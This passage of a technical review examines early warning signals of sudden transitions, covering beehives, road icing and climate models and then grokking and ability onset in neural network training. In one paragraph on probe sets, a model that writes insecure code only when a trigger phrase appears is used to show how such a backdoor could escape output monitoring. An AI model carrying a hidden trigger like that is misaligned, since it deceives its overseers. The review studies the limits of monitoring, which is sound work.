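The falling mean did best, but ten hives are too few to rank these indicators. With five colonies in each group, an indicator with no predictive value would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.19, and every value in the table is within one standard error of 0.5. The simulations of Proverbio and colleagues are stronger evidence against practical use. With a year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant trend at any sampling frequency. In much longer series, the signal became detectable only after about 1,600 days, far longer than a beekeeper has. The real temperature record also contained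 strong slow fluctuations, known as red noise, which can hide changes in recovery.

Yi and Seo had far more events. They got a near-chance result on 2,427 onsets of road icing, and again on 3,091 more at 127 other weather stations, where variance had an AUROC of 0.490 and autocorrelation 0.510. Measuring the recovery time directly worked no better. The median estimate moved from 19 to 113 minutes when they changed how they removed slow trends from the data, so it depended on the processing as much as on the road.

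Icing was nonetheless predictable. Current surface temperature and humidity predicted it three hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.839. Adding recent changes and a running record of cold, moisture and freezing raised the AUROC to 0.885. The road apparently followed the weather into freezing conditions rather than gradually losing stability. In such cases, forecasts should use measurements of the external conditions driving the change.

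A third approach uses neural networks to look for subtler patterns than rising variance. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained detectors on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The detectors' inputs were statistics of the fluctuations across the grid and over time. On Ising runs not used in training, the detectors were 96 per cent accurate for first-order transitions and more than 99 per cent accurate for second-order ones. The F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms, stayed above 0.95 up to nearly 150 simulation steps before the transition.

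A driven magnet can remain in its old state well past the point where the basins are equal, so precursors can appear before it switches. The success with first-order transitions is therefore consistent with the argument about steep basins.

Without further training, the detectors reached AUROCs of up to 0.94 on a model of vegetation collapse and 0.97 on a model of sea ice. These tests were somewhat easy because Dylewsky and colleagues held the control parameter far from its critical value in the runs without a transition, so a detector could do well by detecting that conditions were drifting. The detectors' performance was passable on sediment records of oxygen loss in the eastern Mediterranean. Their AUROCs ranged from below 0.5 to 0.90 on abrupt shifts in four large climate models. Dylewsky and colleagues point out that many of those shifts may not have involved a critical point, in which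 case there was nothing for the detectors to find.

*Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between systems more systematically, using the Ising model, a vegetation model and the stochastic Ginzburg–Landau system from physics. Detectors were reliable on the systems they were trained on. On other systems, their F1 scores ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Swapping the training and test systems often changed the score dramatically. For example, a detector trained on the vegetation model worked much better on the Ginzburg–Landau system than one trained on Ginzburg–Landau did on the vegetation model.

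Their explanation is that the systems share a signature but differ in its strength. A detector trained on a system with a strong signature sets its threshold too high for a system with a weak one. This fits the theory well, since universality determines the form of the equation but not its constants. An alarm calibrated on one system may therefore be unreliable in another.

### Whether the premises hold in neural network training

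Training with constant settings has no external driver, so the driver would have to be something inside the network. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) proposes the overall size of the weights, which weight decay can shrink slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 1.0, settings used in one of the grokking experiments below, weight decay alone would halve a weight in about 1,400 steps. That is slow enough if the network recovers from small disturbances much faster. But the weights are also part of the system that is supposed to be recovering, so the driver and state are less cleanly separated than with a magnet and its field.

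Changing the learning rate causes a more definite problem. Near a minimum with curvature c, a training step with learning rate η is roughly

x_new = (1 − ηc)x + ηg,

where g is random noise in the gradient with standard deviation σ. The autocorrelation from one step to the next is 1 − ηc, and the variance is about ησ²/2c. Suppose c = 1 and the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, as it might in an ordinary training schedule. The autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 although the landscape has not changed. The variance falls about tenfold, the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. A monitor that looked only at autocorrelation would raise a false alarm, and one that required both signals could miss a real flattening. Researchers can correct for a known schedule, but many optimisers also adjust the step size separately for each weight.

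The noise also changes during training. It comes from the random choice of training examples, so its size depends on how much the gradients differ between examples. Once a network has fitted its training set, most examples produce small gradients, and the noise can fade. If s² falls in proportion to k, the variance s²/2k stays constant all the way to the bifurcation. Proverbio and colleagues list state-dependent noise among the reasons why warnings fail.

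A network on the plateau before grokking may not be in a stable state. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes it as sitting on a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, until weight decay pushes it off. Networks without weight decay never grokked, despite strong negative curvature. *How to explain grokking* (2024) instead describes a random walk through the many weight settings that have zero training loss. The value of k is already zero along such a flat region, so there is no restoring force to weaken as generalisation approaches. The variance grows with the time since the walk began.

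With a neural network, unlike a beehive, a researcher can copy a checkpoint, disturb the copy, and measure how quickly it recovers when training continues. This would test for a restoring force directly, without having to infer it from fluctuations.

### The dispute over the order of grokking

Theorists disagree about which kind of transition grokking is, and this affects what a forecaster should expect. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, classify it as first-order. In their analysis, a network after grokking resembles the mixed phase that follows a first-order transition, and its internal representations differ sharply from the earlier ones.

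In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) attribute the delay in grokking to the time it takes for noise to push the network out of a metastable state. They used a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and two features to learn. When they started the network in a state that captured only the stronger feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data, then abruptly learned the other. The logarithm of the waiting time increased linearly with batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the Kramers–Arrhenius law predicts if that ratio acts as an inverse temperature. They varied only the learning rate in this test, not the batch size.

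Noise-driven escape would be the worst case for a forecaster, but the experiment shows only that it can happen. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the network in the trap, and from an ordinary random start it reached the good solution in about 10 passes. The network also could not memorise its data, which they take as a sign that memorisation is not essential to grokking. The mechanism does not seem to extend to induction heads. If it did, smaller batches should shorten the wait because they are noisier, but halving the batch size in Howe's experiments more than doubled the number of steps between alarm and event.

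Other theorists describe grokking as a critical transition, the class in which slowing down is expected. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solve two simple models exactly and derive their critical exponents, the powers that govern behaviour near a critical point. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) fits such exponents by treating the training epoch as temperature and weight decay as a magnetic field. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses results from eight model sizes to argue that training reaches a critical point on its own. If so, the lack of an external driver would matter less.

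Another account fits neither class. As *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises it, Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. They found that the number of accessible states does not collapse between memorising and generalising, so the network does not have to pass through a bottleneck. Recovery in a glass is always slow, so a monitor might record high autocorrelation from the start, with no rise useful as a warning.

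Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these rival claims most carefully, in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained one transformer design on addition modulo p, varying both p and the fraction of the table in the training set, with 50 random seeds for each combination. Their order parameter was how strongly the network's internal activity concentrated in its five main directions. As p grew, the order parameter changed more sharply at a training fraction of roughly 0.4. The variation between seeds also kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it would have levelled off. A standard statistical comparison favoured continued growth by 16.8 points, which is strong support, though only against one simple alternative.

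To determine the order, Bi and colleagues used a measure based on the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / 3⟨m²⟩²,

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages over seeds. A deeply negative U suggests two coexisting phases. If one run in five had m = 1 and the rest had m = 0, for example, U would be −0.67. Extrapolated to infinite p, the lowest values on their finer grid gave −0.67 ± 0.11, which points to a first-order transition. But two phases should also produce two separate clusters of runs, and they found only one. On a coarser grid with smaller p the extrapolated value was close to zero, which points the other way. They leave the order unresolved.

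Even a clear result from this experiment would not settle the forecasting question. Bi and colleagues varied the share of the table used for training, which stays fixed during a run, and measured the networks after they had settled. A continuous transition in that setting would mean large differences between seeds near the critical fraction, but it would not show that any single network recovers more and more slowly in the steps before it groks.

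## Whether a general warning needs the order parameter

Bi and colleagues chose an order parameter before they began their experiment. A developer who wants warning of an unfamiliar change has none to choose. A simple argument suggests that no general warning can work without one:

1. When a stable state weakens, recovery slows down only in the direction in which the state is losing its stability.
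2. A measurement shows the slowing only if it contains that direction, meaning that its value changes when the system moves that way.
3. To choose such a measurement, one has to know the direction.

In the magnet described earlier, this direction is the order parameter, because the basin flattens along the magnetisation. The mathematics supports the claims about slowing and measurement, but the claim that one has to know the direction beforehand is much weaker.

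### How much a poor measurement hides

Suppose a system can move in two independent directions, x and y, with noise of strength s in each. At first it recovers at rate 1 in both. Then the recovery rate in x falls to 0.1, while the rate in y stays at 1. The researcher cannot observe x and y separately, but records

m = 0.1x + y.

The variance of m is 0.01 times the variance of x plus the variance of y, and the formula s²/2k gives the variances of x and y.

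| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x | 0.5 s² | 5 s² |
| Variance of y | 0.5 s² | 0.5 s² |
| Variance of m | 0.505 s² | 0.55 s² |
| Autocorrelation of x at lag 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Autocorrelation of m at lag 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The variance of x rises tenfold, but the variance of m rises by only about 9 per cent. The researcher would need roughly 2,000 independent measurements before the change and another 2,000 after it to distinguish such a small rise from sampling error.

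The slowing eventually shows up in m, because the variance of x keeps growing as its recovery rate approaches zero. But x contributes as much as y only when the rate has fallen to 0.01. By then recovery is so slow that the transition may come before the researcher has enough data. If x had no weight in m, the slowing would never show up there.

Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, give the general form of this result. In the simplest case, the autocorrelation of any measured quantity is a sum of decaying terms,

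C(t) = a₁e^(−k₁t) + a₂e^(−k₂t) + …

The rates k are properties of the system, but the weights a depend on what one measures, so a slow rate can't be detected in a measurement that gives it a weight of zero. Chekroun and Lucarini studied a climate model with 37 latitude bands that can tip from a warm state to a frozen one. When they reduced the sunlight by 2.5 per cent, close to the point where the warm state disappears, the slowest recovery time rose from 6.7 to 14.1 years. They stress that not every observable shows this slowing.

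### Collapses that the wrong variable does not announce

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the most obvious variable to monitor can be the wrong one. They simulated a predator that eats only the adults of its prey species. They slowly raised the predator's death rate, moving the system towards a fold, where the predator population collapses. They added noise to the death rates and recorded the fluctuations of juvenile prey, adult prey and predators for 50,000 time units at each step.

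The relative size of fluctuations in the predator and adult prey populations did not rise before the predators collapsed. Only the juvenile prey showed a warning sign, and only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone or independently on all three groups. When the noise acted on the adult prey alone, or equally on all three groups, no variable showed a warning sign, and the autocorrelations even fell as the collapse approached.

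Recovery slowed, as it must near a fold, but in a direction that consisted almost entirely of juvenile numbers. Noise on the adults pushed the system in the other directions, where recovery was getting faster. A warning therefore needs disturbances that push the system in the direction where recovery is slowing, and a measurement that includes that direction. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the older fish, so they could easily miss a signal in the juveniles.

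This example also shows a gap in the original argument, because a forecaster could identify the correct order parameter, measure it perfectly and still miss the transition. Predator density is an order parameter in the sense used here, since its values before and after the collapse are clearly different. But it gave no warning, because an order parameter may change little when the system moves in the direction that is losing stability.

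Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that predicting whether a signal will appear requires detailed knowledge of the system's mathematical structure, which researchers often get only after the collapse. That is a reasonable warning against relying on one or two variables. But someone who recorded all three populations could have detected the signal in the juveniles without knowing in advance which population would show it, if the noise reached the juveniles.

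### Finding the direction from the fluctuations

A researcher who measures several quantities can estimate the weakening direction instead of guessing it. She computes the *covariance matrix*, which records how much each quantity varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the independent directions of variation, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes using these eigenvalues as warning signals in ecological systems.

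Suppose the researcher in the two-direction example adds a second instrument that records n = x − 0.1y. She still does not know which combination of m and n matters, but the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix shows the full tenfold increase, from 0.505 s² to 5.05 s², and its eigenvector points along x.

The method becomes harder to use as the number of variables grows. When there are as many variables as independent measurements, pure noise produces a largest eigenvalue about four times the true variance. The largest eigenvalue may also belong to a direction that is noisier than the others, so the researcher has to look for growth in the eigenvalue over time rather than at its size.

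The covariance matrix also cannot reveal a direction that no disturbance reaches. Researchers can disturb a copy of a neural network checkpoint themselves, but a random disturbance of ten million weights puts on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length into any one direction. For large networks, they therefore need some way to narrow the search, even if it doesn't identify the order parameter.

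### Comparing outputs on the two sides of a point

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) locate transitions without choosing an order parameter. They treat a language model as a source of random texts and look for points where the probabilities of those texts change quickly as one quantity varies. That quantity can be a number in the prompt, the randomness of the sampling or the training step.

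To score a trial point, they average the text probabilities over the L settings just before it, which gives a distribution p, and over the L settings just after it, which gives q. They then compute an *f-divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are:

D = Σ q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) ).

The sum runs over all possible texts x, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so D is zero when the distributions are identical. The version they mostly use simplifies to

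D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

which reaches 1 when no text is possible under both distributions. Suppose a model answers "True" 90 per cent of the time before the point and 10 per cent after it, and otherwise answers "False". Then D is 0.64. If the shares are 52 and 48 per cent, D is only 0.0016. Arnold and colleagues look for peaks in D.

For neighbouring settings a small distance ΔT apart, this divergence is approximately

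D ≈ ¼ F (ΔT)²,

where F is the *Fisher information*, the average of (∂ log p/∂T)². It measures how sensitive the distribution is to a small change in T. In a physical system at equilibrium, F with respect to temperature is the variance of the energy divided by T⁴, which equals the heat capacity divided by T² (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1). A peak in the heat capacity is a standard sign of a phase transition, so the Fisher information can reveal one without an order parameter.

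For a system at equilibrium, the same formula can be used to calculate the response to a small change in temperature from the fluctuations at one temperature. Training is harder because no such law connects the variety of a network's texts at one checkpoint with how those texts will change by the next. Arnold and colleagues therefore have to compare checkpoints from before and after each trial point.

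In one analysis, L = 6 and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The score for a point halfway between two checkpoints then depends on data from up to 5,500 steps later, and confirming that the score has peaked takes at least another 1,000 steps, so the detection is retrospective. During a run, a developer could restrict the comparison to past checkpoints, but that would measure how fast the outputs were already changing.

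The method works well when the answer is known. Arnold and colleagues asked models whether various numbers were larger than 42. For two models tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, D peaked sharply at 42. For the models without such tuning, D stayed flat because their answers did not depend on whether the number was above or below 42.

In a second test, Arnold and colleagues used just a number as the prompt, and every Pythia model they tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021. They suggest that the peak comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. Mistral and Llama models, whose tokenizers do not treat numbers this way, had no peak there. They found the Pythia peak by varying the prompt of finished models, so it is not a training transition. It shows that a method sensitive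 to any change in the outputs will also detect changes unrelated to what the model has learned.

To study training itself, Arnold and colleagues examined public Pythia checkpoints with 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?". At each checkpoint they generated 1,536 ten-token continuations of each prompt. The average scores for both groups peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000, but some of the peaks for individual prompts came at different times. Arnold and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns different kinds of behaviour at different times, so the transitions found depend partly on the choice of prompts.

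Some of the peaks came from brief outliers rather than transitions. Near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, the outputs for short prompts changed sharply at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to their previous state. A larger L averages out such outliers but also lengthens the delay.

### Order parameters learned from data

Physicists have also tried to learn the order parameter itself. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. In snapshots of the Ising model below its critical temperature, most of the tiny magnets point the same way, up in some snapshots and down in others. The direction of greatest variation therefore gives every magnet nearly the same weight, and a snapshot's position along it is essentially the magnetisation.

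This works because the magnetisation is a simple sum of the measured values. In the XY model, where each magnet can point anywhere in a plane, the important structures include vortices, around which the magnets' directions turn through a full circle. No weighted sum of the magnets' components counts vortices, and *Attention to Order* (Özönder, 2025) cites the XY model as a case where principal component analysis fails. Autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, can capture more complicated patterns, but their compressed description may not contain the order parameter.

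Özönder instead measured how easily a network can learn the data. For each of 29 temperatures, he took 100 Ising snapshots and trained a new transformer to fill in hidden magnets. Ordered snapshots are easier to complete, and the final loss jumped between temperatures of 2.2 and 2.3, a range that includes the known critical temperature of about 2.27. The transformers received no temperature labels, but Özönder sorted the snapshots by temperature beforehand and needed results from both phases to see the jump.

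Marashli, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying quantum phase transitions with minimal prior knowledge by unsupervised learning*, trained autoencoders on chains of quantum magnets across the whole range of a control parameter and looked for abrupt changes in how well the autoencoders reconstructed their input. In one chain, the theoretical transitions are at −1 and 1. When the input was only a list of eigenvalues summarising the entanglement between the two halves of the chain, false peaks appeared at −0.5, 2 and 2.5, because some of the eigenvalues change noticeably at such points even though the phase stays the same. When the input was the full matrix from which those eigenvalues come, the abrupt changes were near −1 and 1.

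They say their method needs no prior knowledge of the order parameter, which is correct in the sense that they did not have to name it. But they still had to find an input that contained the relevant information without misleading features, and they could recognise the false peaks because they already knew where the transitions were. Someone studying an unfamiliar system could not check the peaks this way.

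### Three meanings of knowing the order parameter

"Knowing the order parameter" can mean being able to name it, having it present in the measured data, or having its values from both sides of the transition. The methods differ in which of these they need.

| Method | Name it beforehand | Have it in the measurements | Have values from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe's alarm for induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes, from earlier runs |
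| Variance of one chosen quantity | Usually, to choose well | Yes | No |
| Covariance matrix of many quantities | No | Yes | No |
| Output comparison by Arnold and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned detectors of Marashli and colleagues and Özönder | No | Yes | Yes |

In the rows on variance and covariance, "it" means the direction that loses stability. As in the ecological example, this direction can differ from the most obvious order parameter.

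Every method has to measure the relevant quantity, but nobody has to know in advance which of its measurements that is. The argument therefore establishes a weaker requirement for a general warning than it was meant to.

Only the covariance matrix requires neither a named order parameter nor data from after the transition. It relies on critical slowing down, so it should fail when a transition occurs without it, for example when noise drives a network out of a basin that is still steep. A learned order parameter could also help with forecasting if researchers extracted it from finished runs and tracked it in a new one. They would then be looking for a repeat of a known transition, even if they had no name for it.

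### Changes that no probe reveals

It is hard to ensure that measurements of a language model include the order parameter, because nobody can observe the model's behaviour on every possible input. Researchers use a *probe set*, a fixed collection of inputs on which they observe the model throughout training. Suppose a model learns to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If no probe contains that phrase and the model's answers to other prompts stay the same, its outputs on the probe set will be identical before and after the change.

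If the outputs on the probe set do not differ, no score computed from them will differ either. This limit applies to the f-divergences that Arnold and colleagues use, because processing the data can never increase the difference they measure between two distributions. It also applies to the spectral heat capacity, a proposed warning signal computed from a network's losses on a probe set.

Rare changes are nearly as hard to detect. If a change affects 1 per cent of prompts, a random set of 20 prompts will miss it 82 per cent of the time. If it affects one of the 20, averaging the scores makes the signal 20 times weaker. A method that generates ten tokens will also miss a change that appears only late in an answer. Larger and more varied probe sets help, but choosing them for particular risks requires some of the prior knowledge that a general method was meant to do without.

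Measuring the weights seems to avoid the problem. A network's behaviour depends on its input and its weights, so its response to a given input can change only if some weights change. Complete measurements of the weights therefore record every learned change, including those that no probe reveals.

In practice, researchers have to summarise millions of weights, and the summary can miss a change. Arnold and colleagues sorted each layer's attention weights into 10,000 bins by value and compared the distributions across training. If two weights swap values, the network may behave differently, but the distribution stays the same. If a new circuit changes 1,000 of ten million weights, at most 0.01 per cent of the distribution moves.

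Conversely, a peak in the weight score doesn't prove that the network has learned something. In a simple layered network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can change the distribution of weights in both layers while leaving every output unchanged.

The evidence from Pythia is suggestive at best. The weight distributions changed quickly near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000, in different layers. The change in one layer near step 80,000 coincided with the peak in the outputs, and Arnold and colleagues call the two potentially related. They leave open whether the single-checkpoint outliers are related to the weight changes, and they did not test how often such matches would occur by chance.

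Some measures described earlier depend on a probe set even though they seem not to. The local learning coefficient is a property of the weights, but its estimate depends on the loss on a sample of examples. If a change doesn't affect the loss on those examples, either at the checkpoint or at nearby weights, it doesn't affect the estimate. The circuit rank is computed from the weight matrices alone, so it needs no probe set, but a network can learn a new behaviour without its rank changing. A developer who got an alarm from a measure of the weights would still need suitable inputs to find out whether the network's behaviour had changed.

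### An order parameter built from the answer

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, start from the opposite position, because they know exactly what the network should learn. They analyse a single attention head that has to output, at each position, the token just before it. Such a copy head is the first part of an induction circuit. They approximate the head's attention pattern as a combination of two simple patterns:

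G = c₁ × (equal attention to every position) + c₂ × (attention only to the previous position),

apart from constant factors. The weights c₁ and c₂ are their order parameters. To define c₂, Lavie and colleagues used the correct attention pattern for the task. Someone who did not know that the network would learn to copy could not have written it down.

The control parameter is the number of training sequences, not the training step. For each number, the theory predicts the attention pattern that Bayesian inference would favour, and Lavie and colleagues checked these predictions by training separate networks. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the copying pattern appeared suddenly at about 300 sequences. In the theory, this is a first-order transition, in which the solution that attends equally to all positions is still locally stable when copying becomes better.

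They also studied *linear attention*, a simplified version without the normalisation step. The first change was a second-order phase transition. Between 20 and 100 sequences, the head gradually began to attend to all positions equally, and the theory predicts growing fluctuations in c₁ beforehand. Copying developed later, in a smooth change that was not another phase transition.

The comparison suggests that the kind of transition can matter more than knowing the order parameter. With softmax attention, someone who knew c₂ and measured it exactly would still find no growing fluctuations before copying takes over. With linear attention, someone who didn't know about c₁ could in principle detect growing fluctuations from the covariance of all the entries in the attention matrix. But this would be a warning of equal attention to every position, not of copying, which is the more useful ability.

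Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong if it means that no forecast is possible, because their own theory predicts how much data the transition needs. At leading order, the amount grows as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples it. A developer could use such a formula without seeing any precursor, although this one applies only to this task and this simplified network.

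Their result also compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it does not show what happens from step to step within one run. Even if the copy head forms without warning, its appearance can still be an early sign of an ability that depends on it, as the previous-token head was for induction in Howe's experiments.

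## General warning signals tested on neural networks

Lavie and colleagues defined an order parameter from the correct solution to the task. Other researchers have built *label-free signals*, which are meant to predict the arrival of an ability without testing for it. They have tried these signals mostly on grokking, because it takes little compute to repeat many times and its timing is easy to identify afterwards.

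### Swapping two training steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses the *commutator defect*, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. A researcher draws two random batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the current weights, she takes a step on A and then one on B. She then returns to the same weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, relative to the sizes of the steps:

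D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / ( ‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖ ).

θ_AB and θ_BA are the end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on the two batches, and η is the step size. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero. On a curved surface, the step on A changes the gradient then computed on B. Xu takes the median over nine pairs of batches. Each pair needs only four gradient calculations, so the defect takes much less computation than the local learning coefficient.

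Dividing by the step sizes can make the defect rise when the gradients shrink, even if the curvature stays the same. In a network with a single weight, where the loss on both batches has curvature 1, the formula reduces to |1/g_B − 1/g_A| for small steps. Gradients of 1 and 2 give a defect of 0.5, and gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 give a defect of 5. Gradients tend to shrink whenever a network fits its training set, whether or not it will later generalise. In a real network the curvature often shrinks too, which offsets some of the effect. A researcher would have to record the gradients separately to interpret a rise in the defect.

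The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97, using three seeds for each operation. The models grokked four of the operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². In all 12 of those runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90 per cent, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps.

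An alarm that goes off at step 1,600 of every run, without measuring anything, does about as well. The four operations grokked at about step 2,700 on average, so this alarm would have had a mean lead of about 1,100 steps.

The other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, but their defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its early value, beyond the tenfold threshold. In the grokking runs it grew at least 513-fold, so the two groups are completely separate by the end of training, although their curves overlap early on. Networks trained without weight decay showed a comparable rise and did not generalise either. Xu concludes that the defect detects a reorganisation of the loss landscape but does not predict whether grokking will follow.

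A stricter threshold, such as 100 times the early value, would have excluded the two failed operations. But it would also have triggered later in the grokking runs, and testing whether it separates the groups while still giving enough warning to be useful would require new runs.

The signal also depends on the learning rate. Xu repeated the experiment at six rates with three seeds each, and the same four operations grokked at every rate. That makes 72 runs of those operations, but only 43 grokking runs had a detectable alarm from which to measure the lead. Many of the missing alarms were probably at high learning rates, because the defect there peaked at about 20 to 60, barely above the absolute threshold.

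### A law that takes the date as input

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu extended the test to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it outputs the number of open brackets at each position in a string. Xu kept the alarm rule from modular arithmetic, which is a strength because the thresholds could not then be tuned to the new tasks.

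On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came first in 11 of them and never went off in the other. Of the 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, and the per-run results list an earlier alarm for each. Xu fitted the SCAN leads with the law

lead = 0.149 × t^1.180,

where t is the step at which the network groks. Refitting the 11 published runs gives the same constants, and the law explains 99 per cent of the variance. But t is the date a forecaster wants to know. Anyone who already had it could subtract the alarm time and would not need the law.

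For runs that grok after about step 39,000, the formula predicts a lead longer than the time to grokking. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, and its predicted lead is about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm 25,000 steps before training began. The actual lead was 112,000 steps.

Solving the equation for the grokking date does not make it a reliable predictor. For an alarm at step 1,000, it gives two possible dates, about step 2,600 and about step 33,000, but three SCAN runs with alarms at that step grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. For an alarm after about step 2,400, the equation has no solution, yet the slowest run's alarm came at step 3,000.

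The fit is excellent because most of the lead is the grokking date itself. All the SCAN alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking dates ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. If an alarm always went off at the same step c, its lead over grokking at step t would be t − c, and the slope on logarithmic axes would be t/(t − c), which is always greater than 1. Xu reads the exponent above 1 as evidence that the warning window grows faster than the training time, but an alarm at a fixed step would produce the same pattern. An alarm fixed at step 1,500 would have preceded grokking in all 12 successful SCAN runs, while the defect preceded it in 11.

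A useful alarm should also distinguish between seeds trained with the same settings. These are the Dyck results at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

At the higher rate, the alarm came at the same step in every run, so it could not rank the runs by when they would grok. At the lower rate, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. Three runs are too few to establish a reversed relationship, but they show no sign of the close agreement Howe found between the previous-token head and induction.

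The size of the lead depends heavily on how one dates grokking. In the main analysis, a network has grokked when its accuracy stays at or above 98 per cent for three evaluations. In a later analysis of the same seeds, Xu uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95 per cent. The alarms occur at the same steps in both analyses, but the change in definition reduces the mean lead from 4,733 to 800 steps for the three Dyck runs at the higher learning rate, and from 5,767 to 2,033 steps for three SCAN runs.

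Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but counts a control as a false positive if it grokked, rather than if the alarm went off. This matters because the defect rose in similar controls on modular arithmetic.

Another label-free signal, the degree to which the weights move along a single direction, failed to generalise across the three tasks. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, the movement was at first mostly along one direction, and this concentration began to fall before grokking. On SCAN, it kept rising through grokking and afterwards. Someone who had studied only the first two tasks might well have concluded that the fall always precedes grokking.

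The effect of changing the defect directly also varied by task. In modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction of the discrepancy between the two orders, and all 27 runs still generalised at about step 3,200. On the Dyck task, a single large push roughly halved the time to grokking. On SCAN, such a push prevented grokking within the training budget, while milder random disturbances made grokking about 32 per cent faster. The defect may therefore be related to the process that leads to generalisation, but a high value does not have the same consequences on every task.

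### The precision ratio

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) looks for the moment when a network's hidden states, the numbers passed between its layers, can first separate into groups. Yang fits a small statistical model, or probe, to the hidden states without affecting the network. The probe describes them as K round clusters of equal width. Its *precision* β is the inverse of the clusters' variance, so a high precision means narrow clusters. All the cluster centres start at the mean of the data.

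Consider one direction in which the hidden states have variance σ². Suppose there are two centres, and one moves a small distance ε to one side and the other moves ε to the opposite side. The probe's average error, measured by the negative log-likelihood, changes by approximately

(βε²/2) × (1 − βσ²).

The first part of the bracket is the cost of moving the centres away from the mean. The second is the gain from having a centre closer to the points on each side. Separation reduces the error once β exceeds 1/σ², and this happens first in the direction with the greatest variance. The critical precision is therefore

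β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If the greatest variance is 4, for example, the critical precision is 0.25. The warning signal is the ratio β/β_c, and the centres start to separate when it passes 1. Since this threshold comes from the theory, nobody has to choose it from past runs.

However, passing 1 is a weak condition. As long as the centres coincide, the best-fitting precision is the inverse of the average variance over all directions. The greatest variance exceeds this average whenever the data spread further in some directions than in others. A probe that fits its precision well will therefore pass the critical value for any such data, even a single elongated cloud with no distinct groups.

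Yang tested the ratio on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, with three seeds for each configuration. Here p is the modulus, and grokking means that held-out accuracy exceeds 50 per cent:

| Configuration | Mean step at which the ratio passes 1 | Mean step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| p = 97, weight decay 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| p = 113, weight decay 1.0 | 39 | 6,633 |
| p = 97, weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
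| p = 97, half the table used for training | 54 | 1,250 |
| p = 97, no weight decay | 36 | none within 50,000 steps |

Except where the table shows otherwise, the first four configurations used 30 per cent of the addition table for training. The ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs, so as a warning of grokking it would be a false alarm in the three that never grokked. In those three it passed 1 at about the same step as in their otherwise identical counterparts. A higher threshold would not help, because the logarithm of the ratio ended higher without weight decay (6.07 on average) than in the configurations that grokked (4.07 to 4.88).

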